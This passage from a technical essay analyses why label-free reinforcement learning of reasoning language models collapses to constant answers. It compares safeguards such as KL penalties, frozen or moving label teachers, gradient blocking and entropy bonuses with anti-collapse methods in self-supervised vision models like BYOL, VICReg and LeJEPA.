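| β | Correct answer, reverse KL | Correct answer, K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 3.8% |
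| 0.04 | less than a billionth | 1.5% |
| 0.005 | practically 0 | 0.2% |

No value of β leaves the policy better than it started. At the start, the penalty has no gradient and the reward for agreement favors the wrong answer, so the probability of the correct answer falls until the penalty stops it. If an outside check had supplied the reward, that probability would have settled above 38 percent for every β under the same penalty. A reference policy can preserve what the model had already learned, but it contains no information about which of its answers are right.

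The KL penalty makes complete collapse, where the policy gives the same answer to every problem, score slightly worse than full agreement on each problem's initially more likely answer. In the earlier example, every problem starts at 60/40, with half favouring A and half favouring B. If the policy always gives the answer that started at 60%, the divergence is −ln 0.6, or 0.511, per problem. If it answers A to everything, the divergence rises to −ln 0.4, or 0.916, on the problems that favoured B, so the average is 0.203 higher. With β at 0.005, the collapsed policy scores only 0.001 less. This protection comes from the objective, but a difference that small won't often determine where training goes.

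The penalty could also stop the shared push before it grows. At the start of training, it does so only if β exceeds ½ − 6(p − ½)², where p is the model's initial probability of giving its most likely answer to each problem. When p is 0.62, this threshold is 0.41. Recipes for reasoning models usually set β about a hundred times lower.

### Penalized runs that collapse anyway

The experiments are consistent with this estimate. Ye and colleagues set β to 0.005, and majority-vote training collapsed. Zhang and colleagues used a similar setup with a coefficient between 0.001 and 0.005, and their majority-vote runs also collapsed, on several models and two sets of problems. Wang and colleagues, whose training objective has no KL term, saw the same rise and fall. These results show that a penalty of the usual size isn't enough to prevent collapse, but they don't isolate the effect of β, because Ye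 and colleagues kept it fixed and the studies differ in other ways.

The penalty is still small for real problems, which have far more than two possible answers. If the reference policy answers 1 to some problem once in a thousand times, a policy that always answers 1 has a KL divergence from it of ln 1,000, or 6.9. At β = 0.005, this reduces the objective by 0.035, while going from 70 percent agreement among the samples to perfect agreement adds 0.3. The penalty would outweigh that gain only with β above about 0.043, and then only for answers this unlikely under the reference policy.

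A low overall KL divergence can also hide a collapse in accuracy. In Ye and colleagues' ten-epoch runs, accuracy under majority voting fell to almost zero while the KL divergence stayed low. When they measured the answer tokens separately, they found that divergence rose sharply there, while the rest of the response changed slowly. In a response of 500 tokens, a divergence of 6.9 on a single answer token adds only 0.014 to the per-token average, so a developer watching that average could easily miss the collapse. By contrast, the divergence spiked when they rewarded confidence, which changes every part of the response.

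A direct test would repeat the same majority-vote run with β at 0, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5. By the estimates above, 0.005 and 0.05 should make little difference to the collapse, while 0.5 should prevent most of the collapse but also most of the learning.

### Labels from an older copy

An older copy of the model can instead supply the labels, which is closer to what BYOL's target network does. The program samples answers from this label teacher, takes the majority, and rewards the policy for matching it. If Q is the chance that the teacher's majority is A, the policy's drift in the two-answer model is

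p(1 − p)(2Q − 1).

With a frozen teacher, Q never changes. If the teacher answers A 60 percent of the time, Q is 0.648 with three votes, and the policy moves towards A until it always gives that answer, even if A is wrong. A frozen teacher therefore does not help with the problem that starts at 38 percent.

But a frozen teacher does keep a shared push from reinforcing itself across problems. With majority voting, the same shared push of 0.2 on problems at 60 and 40 percent produced a further average push of +0.021. With a frozen teacher the average is −0.003, so the push shrinks. The labels don't follow the policy, so a drift towards A no longer produces more labels of A.

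A constant answer is also no longer optimal. If the teacher favours each answer on half of the problems, always answering A earns 0.5 on average, while giving the teacher's favourite on each problem earns 0.648. The difference of 0.148 is much larger than the 0.001 from the KL penalty. The same frozen model protects against collapse far better as a source of labels than as the reference for a KL penalty, because its answers vary between problems and the policy can't change them. BYOL's frozen random target prevented collapse for the same reason.

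A teacher that follows the policy as a moving average gives up part of this. Once it has caught up with a collapsed policy, it labels every problem A, and the constant answer again earns the full reward. The teacher can only delay the process. Let s be the rate at which a small shared push grows when the teacher is an exact copy of the policy, and κ the fraction of the gap that the teacher closes at each step. For undecided problems the growth rate g satisfies

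g(g + κ) = κs.

If an exact copy would let the push double every 50 steps, the slower teachers give:

| Gap closed per step | Steps for the push to double |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89 |
| 0.1% | 213 |
| 0.01% | 614 |
| 0 (frozen) | never |

A delay could help more here than it does with a moving KL reference, which slows useful and harmful changes alike. The policy can become certain of the teacher's current labels before the teacher moves, but the shared push grows only as fast as the teacher's updates transmit it. A slow teacher therefore favours the individual problems in Ding's race. If they become certain first, the shared push fades and training does not reach the collapsed solution, even though that solution remains optimal. The protection would then come from the training dynamics, as in BYOL.

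### Co-rewarding's test of the idea

Zhang and colleagues modelled Co-rewarding-II on BYOL and similar methods. For each problem, the policy writes eight responses and the label teacher writes eight more. Early in training, each update moves the teacher about 1 percent of the way toward the policy, and by the end it hardly moves at all.

The schedule keeps this teacher closer to a frozen one than you might expect of an average. If the program updates the teacher once per step in a 300-step run, about 23 percent of its final weights still come from the starting model, and another 54 percent come from policies in the first half of the run. BYOL, by contrast, trains for hundreds of passes through ImageNet, long enough to replace its target's weights many times over.

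Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy on 5,000 held-out problems. All three baselines, majority voting and two rewards for confidence, collapsed on both sets of training problems. Co-rewarding-II stayed stable with every model. Its labels became more accurate throughout training, while the accuracy of majority-vote labels rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a different source of labels, Co-rewarding-I. It uses the majority answer to a reworded problem as the label for the original, and vice versa. This resembles the use of two views of one image in joint-embedding learning. But both sets of labels come from the current policy, and a policy that answers 0 to everything gives the same answer to both versions. Co-rewarding-I was stable on one set of problems and collapsed on the other, DAPO-14k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewording changed the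 DAPO problems too little.

Even the stable result may depend on the length of the run. Zhang and colleagues trained for about 200 steps on those problems. When Ye and colleagues trained with the rewording method for ten epochs, or nearly 600 steps, the model drifted into high uncertainty. The longest Co-rewarding-II runs lasted about 330 steps. They show that a slow teacher delays collapse well past the point where majority voting fails, but not that it prevents collapse indefinitely.

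### A frozen teacher compared with a moving one

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the teacher:

| Model and training problems | MATH500, frozen | MATH500, moving | GSM8K, frozen | GSM8K, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 78.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 79.2% | 80.8% | 89.5% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 45.0% | 49.8% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
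| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 47.0% | 49.8% | 78.9% | 79.3% |

Across these four settings and eight tests, the moving teacher scored higher in 29 of 32 comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. Many of the differences are small, and tests of the same model aren't independent of each other, but the direction is consistent.

A moving teacher probably does better because its labels improve as the policy improves. With Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, the frozen teacher's labels stayed at about 25 percent correct. BYOL's frozen random target had the same weakness, but a pretrained teacher is a far better starting point. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4 percent on MATH500 and 27.8 percent on GSM8K. Training with the frozen teacher raised the GSM8K score by 61 points, compared with 66 for the moving teacher.

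Some of that improvement probably comes from writing the answer in the expected form. Zhang and colleagues measured 24.7 percent on GSM8K for an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while Ye and colleagues measured 71.0 percent for the same model with a different evaluation setup. A model can gain a lot from labels that are mostly wrong if it was losing points for reasons other than its arithmetic.

The policy trained with a frozen teacher had not collapsed when it was tested, since its scores are far above the 3 to 5 percent of the collapsed models. It could still have collapsed later, because the majority-vote scores for Qwen3-4B-Base in the main comparison were also good before that model collapsed. The flat accuracy of the frozen teacher's labels doesn't show whether the policy collapsed, because the teacher's weights don't change and its labels stay equally accurate whatever happens to the policy.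 The two-answer model predicts that a policy trained by a frozen teacher won't drift to one answer for everything. An accuracy curve for a long run would test this prediction.

The experiment also changes two things at once. Co-rewarding-II uses the same copy of the model as label teacher and as reference policy for the KL penalty, to avoid keeping another large model in memory. Freezing the teacher therefore freezes the reference too. The penalty probably has little effect in either case because its coefficient is 0.001, so the difference most likely comes from the labels. Keeping a frozen reference alongside a moving teacher would separate the two effects, but would require a third copy in memory.

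Early stopping is a strong alternative when some labelled problems are available. On DAPO-14k, the majority-vote version of Qwen3-8B-Base scored 78.6 percent on MATH500 and 91.7 percent on GSM8K, slightly better than the frozen teacher. This is probably because its scores also come from before collapse. Training on true answers reached 86.6 percent on MATH500. The moving teacher trained stably but closed only part of the gap, reaching 80.6 percent.

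### Blocking the gradient at the final answer

Ye and colleagues kept the same source of reward but changed which tokens receive gradient from it. Their method, OM-GRPO, computes the reward from the final answers but blocks the gradient on the boxed answer, so the reward still trains the reasoning that leads up to it. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with the share of samples that gave the same answer, and added votes by showing the model pairs of its own solutions and asking for a short answer.

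Training stayed stable for ten epochs, with accuracy close to that from training on true answers. When Ye and colleagues removed only the block on answer tokens, the collapse returned. They also tried letting part of the gradient through to those tokens. A quarter of it caused no problems, but half made accuracy decline slowly, and three quarters made it collapse quickly.

This method is the closest counterpart of stop-gradient in label-free training. It blocks the gradient at the tokens the reward would otherwise change. This removes only the part of the update that leads most directly to a constant answer, which would still earn the full reward. Majority voting already blocks the gradient through the label, which is the block that matters in SimSiam, but that block does not help here.

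The KL penalty is a secondary part of Ye and colleagues' explanation. It adds up over tokens, so a policy that changes only its final answer is penalized on a few tokens, while one that also changes its reasoning is penalized on many. Suppose the reference policy gives each of 100 reasoning tokens a probability of 0.1, and the trained policy always writes them. The divergence is then 230, and at β = 0.005 the penalty is 1.15, more than the whole reward for agreement. The penalty could therefore be too weak to stop the answer from changing but still strong enough to keep the reasoning close to the reference policy's.

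That argument assumes that a policy can reach a constant answer through its reasoning only by changing a fixed fraction of the tokens, but a single added sentence might be enough. Ten such tokens would have a penalty of 0.115, which a large gain in agreement could easily outweigh. The experiments are more reassuring than the proof, since the divergence of both answer and reasoning tokens stayed low and the samples for a problem didn't converge on the same reasoning. But all of these runs used a β of 0.005, so they don't show whether the penalty contributed anything.

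Averaged over nine tests, OM-GRPO scored higher than majority voting with all three models, even though Ye and colleagues chose the majority-vote checkpoint from before its collapse:

| Model | Majority voting | OM-GRPO | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

Majority voting still collapsed with a larger model, but less severely. With Qwen3-14B-Base, it peaked at 79.8 percent on the held-out problems and ended at 75.1 percent, while OM-GRPO peaked at 80.6 percent and ended at 80.3 percent. This fits Ding's finding that confident models are harder to pull towards a shared answer.

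Some results are impossible in the two-answer model, where a problem with a wrong majority only gets worse. Ye and colleagues followed 3,795 problems that the untrained policy had failed in all eight attempts, and by the end of training the policy had solved about 65 percent of them at least once. Some of this comes from repeated attempts, but average accuracy on these problems also rose to about 49 percent. Real problems share methods as well as biases, so training on correctly labeled problems can overturn a wrong majority on others. A later version of Ding's theory includes this effect, which can prevent collapse at any number of problems if it is strong enough.

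Blocking the answer also helped with writing tasks, which have no majority answer. Ye and colleagues rewarded a model for low entropy in its final text. The model soon answered nearly every prompt with the same three dots unless the answer was blocked, in which case its scores fell at first and then recovered.

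## Protection built into the objective instead of the training dynamics

OM-GRPO still gives a constant answer the full reward but blocks part of the update, whereas a frozen label teacher makes the constant answer score worse. Every safeguard against collapse can be classified by whether it changes the objective or the training dynamics, and some that look alike differ in which they change.

### Two tests

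The optimum test is whether the collapsed solution still gets the best possible score, and the endurance test is whether the protection would hold if training never stopped. The answers depend on the kind of collapse, so the table specifies which kind.

| Device | Collapse of | Is collapse still optimal? | Does the protection survive unlimited training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient with a predictor | Representations | Yes | Not guaranteed |
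| EMA target network | Representations | Yes | Not guaranteed, and it fails early without a predictor |
| Clipping | Outputs | Yes | No, because the limit moves with every batch |
| KL penalty to an EMA reference | Outputs | Yes | No, because the penalty vanishes once the reference catches up |
| KL penalty to a frozen reference | Outputs | No, for any β above zero | Yes, but it may preserve almost nothing |
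| Frozen label teacher | Answers | No, if the teacher's answers vary between problems | Yes, but the labels never improve |

A frozen reference policy belongs with the label teacher under the tests, although it looks like a target network. The label teacher protects only against a collapse of answers. It doesn't prevent a collapse of outputs on a single problem, because the best policy there always gives the teacher's top answer.

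A device can fail the optimum test and still prevent collapse in practice. In the one-dimensional model of SimSiam, once the weight has settled, only random differences between batches could push it into collapse. Yao and colleagues note that people usually train a model once and stop long before such a collapse becomes likely. Dynamics-based protection may therefore be enough for a run of ordinary length.

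Passing both tests doesn't guarantee much protection either. In the 50/50 example, where A earns 1 and B earns 0, a policy that always answers A scores 0.313 less than the optimal policy when β is 1. At β = 0.1 the difference is 0.0000045. When β is small, a collapsed policy therefore scores almost as well as the optimal one. The size of this difference matters as much as whether it exists, and joint-embedding methods with objective-based protection make it much larger.

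### Charging for a constant output

*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) adds two terms to the matching loss and drops the stop-gradient, the predictor and the target network. The network turns a batch of n images into two sets of vectors, Z and Z′, one for each view. Each vector has d = 8,192 coordinates.

- Invariance: s = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖², the average squared distance between the two views of an image.
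- Variance: v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zʲ) + ε)), where zʲ is coordinate j across the batch and ε is 0.0001. A coordinate adds to the loss if its standard deviation is below about 1.
- Covariance: c(Z) = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} C_{ij}², where C is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. This discourages coordinates from repeating one another.

The full loss is

25 s + 25 [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c(Z) + c(Z′).

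If the network returns the same vector for every image, the two views match and the outputs don't vary, so the invariance and covariance terms are zero. The variance term is 1 − √0.0001 = 0.99 for each view, which makes the loss 25 × 1.98 = 49.5. In SimSiam, the same network would have the lowest possible loss.

The covariance term penalizes a network that satisfies the variance term by copying one varying feature into all 8,192 coordinates. Every entry of the covariance matrix would then be 1, and c would be 8,191 for each view.

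A linear classifier on VICReg's representations from a standard 50-layer network reached 73.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Bardes and colleagues list 71.3 percent for SimSiam and 74.3 percent for BYOL. Protection through the objective therefore works about as well as protection through the training dynamics, at least on this test.

### How heavy the variance term has to be

A protective term in the objective can still fail if its weight is too small. Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, varied the weight μ of the variance term over five orders of magnitude, using an 18-layer network and the small images of CIFAR-10. (Dizayee averages the squared distance over coordinates and gives it a weight of 1, so μ isn't comparable with the weight of 25 above.) Accuracy was about 89.6 percent at μ = 1 and 76.6 percent at μ = 0.01. At μ = 0.003, all three runs collapsed.

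Dizayee also tested Bardes and colleagues' claim that the term must use the standard deviation because a version based on the variance would stop pushing vectors apart as they shrink. The variance version did just as well at μ = 1, but it collapsed at 0.35 and below.

A short calculation that isn't in Dizayee's paper accounts for both thresholds. Suppose every coordinate has standard deviation S, and the two views of an image have correlation ρ. The average squared distance per coordinate is then 2(1 − ρ)S². With the variance version, the loss is

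2(1 − ρ)S² + 2μ(1 − S²) = 2μ + 2S²(1 − ρ − μ).

If μ is below 1 − ρ, a smaller S always lowers the loss, so the vectors shrink to a point. With the standard deviation, the same steps give a threshold of 2√ε(1 − ρ). Setting ρ to 0.625 fits the first row of the table, and the other two rows then follow without further fitting:

| Version of the term | Calculated threshold for μ | Observed threshold |
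|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.375 | between 0.35 and 0.4 |
| Standard deviation, ε = 0.0001 | 0.0075 | between 0.003 and 0.01 |
| Standard deviation, ε = 0.01 | 0.075 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The small constant ε, included only for numerical stability, therefore affects whether training collapses. The last row is based on one run at each weight.

The correlation ρ rises during training as the network learns to match views. With the variance version at μ = 0.3, a constant output has a loss of 0.6. A trained network with ρ = 0.9 and S = 1 would have a loss of only 0.2, so collapse would not be optimal. The objective can still fail to prevent collapse, because an untrained network whose views match poorly may shrink to a point before it reaches that correlation. This would explain why the surviving runs closest to the thresholds looked just like collapsing ones for the first 35 to 50 epochs.

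### Constraining the whole distribution

Variance and covariance don't fully describe a set of vectors. If the first coordinate is a standard normal number u and the second is u or −u with equal chance, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, which satisfies VICReg's two protective terms. Yet all the points lie on two crossing lines, and the second coordinate adds only a sign to the information in the first.

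*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses this X-shaped distribution to argue for constraining the entire distribution. It proposes that the vectors follow an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell curve in every direction. It proves that, when nothing is known about later tasks, this shape minimizes the worst-case error of simple predictors trained on the representations.

Their regularizer, SIGReg, projects the batch onto random directions and tests whether each set of projections looks like a standard normal distribution. For projections x₁, …, x_N, the test statistic is

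N ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, where φ(t) = (1/N) Σⱼ exp(i t xⱼ).

If the distribution were exactly standard normal, φ would equal exp(−t²/2), and w gives less weight to large t. The loss is (1 − λ) times the squared distance between views plus λ times the average statistic. LeJEPA recommends λ = 0.05.

With the weighting in the published code, a network that returns zero for every image gets a statistic of about 0.41N, or 105 for a batch of 256. For normally distributed vectors, the statistic averages about 1.06. Once the statistic is multiplied by λ, the constant network's total loss is about 5.2. A network with the right output distribution but unrelated outputs for different views of the same image would have a total loss of about 1.2, so complete collapse is far from optimal.

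Balestriero and LeCun removed the stop-gradient, the predictor and the teacher without causing collapse. They trained about 50 architectures on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all reached 91.5 to 95 percent accuracy. On the full ImageNet, their best reported accuracy was 79 percent, with a large vision transformer. Averaging the weights of the network that supplies the target still helped transformers slightly, which agrees with Chen and He's view of the moving average.

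Partial collapse is harder for SIGReg to detect. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, constructed batches of 256 vectors that used only some of their 64 dimensions and adjusted them to minimize the SIGReg statistic. All the batches that used 48 dimensions passed the test, and so did 90 percent of those that used 32. Adding more random directions did not help, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 allowed the test to detect the 48-dimensional collapse.

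The reason is sampling noise. When vectors fill only 48 of 64 dimensions, the spread of their projections differs across directions, with a variance of about 0.010. But even for perfect data, a spread estimated from 256 images has a variance of about 0.008, so the two cases look alike. With 1,024 images, the noise falls to 0.002.

Das and Chaudhari also question the Gaussian target. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. The matching term works against this independence, because giving ambiguous images shorter vectors reduces the distance between their views. Enforcing the lengths and directions separately gave 81.0 percent accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 80.0 percent when they also enforced independence and 78.9 percent with SIGReg. A precisely stated objective can therefore protect a property that lowers accuracy.

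Balestriero and LeCun describe accuracy as stable across values of λ, but Das and Chaudhari point out that it varied by up to 7.7 points on the 100-class subset. Both descriptions are fair, since even the worst of those runs did not collapse.

### A penalty for leaving an earlier checkpoint

VICReg and LeJEPA use no older copy. DINOv3, a family of vision models that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, uses one much as a KL penalty does. In long training runs, the models kept improving at classifying whole images, but their representations of individual patches deteriorated, which hurt tasks such as outlining objects. This loss of detail is much milder than a collapse to a constant, and Siméoni and colleagues added Gram anchoring to stop it.

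The method compares the similarities between patches. If X holds the normalized vectors of all the patches in an image, the Gram matrix XXᵀ lists the cosine similarity of every pair. The added term is the squared difference between the current model's Gram matrix and that of an earlier checkpoint whose patch representations were still good:

‖XXᵀ − X_early X_earlyᵀ‖².

Suppose the patches showing a dog's head and the grass beside it have a similarity of 0.1 in the early checkpoint, and further training raises this to 0.6. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so it adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the penalty. Rotating all the patch vectors together adds nothing, so the model can keep changing as long as it preserves the similarities between patches.

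Measuring distance from an older copy of the model is closer to the KL penalty than BYOL's target network is. When that copy is a fixed checkpoint, the degraded solution scores worse, so the objective itself provides the protection. But Siméoni and colleagues also periodically replaced the checkpoint with a newer one, which resembles a hard reset of the reference policy and removes the fixed limit on drift.

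DINOv3 also has a moving-average teacher that supplies training targets, as in BYOL, so a single training run uses both a target network and an anchor. The target network evidently did not provide the same protection as the anchor.

### Entropy bonuses in language models

The most direct way to discourage a collapse of outputs is to reward variety. An entropy bonus adds αH(π) to the objective, where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the policy's entropy on a prompt and α is the bonus's weight. It needs no second model. If there are M possible responses, then

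KL(π ‖ uniform) = ln M − H(π),

so the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose frozen reference gives every response the same probability. It passes both tests for the same reason that the penalty does.

A uniform reference works poorly for text, though. Suppose responses are 500 tokens long, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and only one response earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The optimal policy gives that response at least half the probability only if α is below 1/(500 ln 100,000), or about 0.00017. Real problems have many correct responses, but these are still a tiny fraction of all possible strings. A pretrained reference policy avoids this difficulty because it gives almost no probability to gibberish.

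Entropy usually falls when a checking program supplies the reward. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain this through a covariance, as Ding recounts. If an update changes the logit of response y (its score before the probabilities are normalized) by a small amount Δ(y), entropy changes by approximately

−Cov(log π(y), Δ(y)).

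Entropy therefore falls when training favors responses that are already likely. If a policy gives A 80 percent and B 20 percent, raising A's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.022, and raising B's logit by 0.1 increases it by about the same amount. A capable model's correct answers are often its common ones, so ordinary training progress makes its responses less varied.

Cui and colleagues found an ordinary entropy bonus difficult to tune, since small weights had little effect and large ones made entropy explode. A bonus also failed to keep GRPO from collapsing in Sinha and colleagues' grid experiments. MARA avoids part of the problem by encouraging variety only among high-reward responses.

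### Varied answers that are all wrong

An entropy bonus on each prompt would also oppose the useful effect of majority voting, which is to make the policy more certain of its answer to each problem. Ding instead applies the bonus to the answers pooled over a batch. In the two-answer model, the bonus is b H(p̄), where b is its weight and p̄ is the average probability of A over the problems in the batch.

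If the policy answers A 90 percent of the time on one problem and 10 percent on another, p̄ is 0.5 and the entropy is at its maximum, 0.693. The bonus then has zero gradient, even though the policy is fairly certain of both answers. If both problems are at 90 percent, the entropy is 0.325 and the bonus pushes both probabilities down. A policy that always answers A gets no bonus. With b = 0.5, it scores 0.347 less than an equally certain policy that answers A on half the problems. In the earlier example, the difference under the usual KL penalty was about 0.001.

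Ding calculates how large b must be to stop a small shared push from growing. For problems at probability p, the threshold is

b_c = (½ − 6(p − ½)²) / (4p(1 − p)).

This is 0.5 for undecided problems and 0.44 at p = 0.62. In simulations of the model, no run with b at 0.5 or more collapsed, even with 8,192 problems, and accuracy stayed at 78 percent. With b = 0.25, runs with 8,192 problems collapsed, but those with 512 did not.

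The bonus also kept Ding's small transformer for comparing sums of digits from collapsing to a constant answer. Seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, two of eight with b = 0.25, and none of 24 with b at 0.5 or more. But accuracy fell from 82 percent to about chance even in the protected runs. The network gave both answers about equally often and with high confidence, following a rule that had little to do with the sums. None of the simple digit features Ding tried matched this rule more than 58 percent of the time.

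The pooled entropy limits only a push that moves every problem towards the same answer. A network shares many other parameters, and some of them move half the problems towards A and the other half towards B, which leaves p̄ at 0.5. Ding measured how strongly training amplifies each pattern at the start. The strength was about 14,500 for the uniform push, and 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300 for the next three patterns. An update's average effect on the problem that produced it was 94. Once the bonus suppressed the uniform push, the next strongest pattern became dominant.

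A frozen label teacher should also block these other patterns, at least in the linearized model, because it fixes a separate label for each problem, whereas the bonus fixes only one average. Once the policy favors the teacher's label on every problem, any small push away from those labels shrinks, whichever combination of problems it affects.

### What each kind of protection depends on

Protection written into the objective is explicit, so a developer can calculate in advance how badly a collapsed solution would score. The developer can also choose a term for a particular danger, such as a χ² penalty for rare but very large reward errors. The training loss is also more informative than in BYOL, where a low loss could equally mean collapse. Balestriero and LeCun report a rank correlation of about 85 percent between LeJEPA's training loss and later classification accuracy, rising to nearly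 99 percent after a correction for λ.

However, the developer has to know what the objective should reward. Suppose the correct answer is A for 90 percent of the problems. With b = 0.5, a policy that always answers every problem correctly gets a batch-level bonus of 0.163. A policy that changes enough of those answers to reach an even split gets 0.347, and it loses nothing under majority voting because its answers to each problem still agree with one another. The bonus therefore favors getting 40 percent of the problems wrong.

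Methods that rely on training dynamics need no such specification. SimSiam has no loss term for decorrelated coordinates, yet its predictor and stop-gradient produce them. OM-GRPO blocks the gradient at the final answer without assuming how often each answer should occur. However, changing an optimizer setting, such as weight decay, can remove the protection these methods provide. Dizayee's thresholds show that a penalty's weight can matter just as much, but a single weight is easier to test than a combination of optimizer settings.

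The two kinds of protection can also be combined. Bardes and colleagues report that adding their variance term to other joint-embedding methods stabilized training and improved results.
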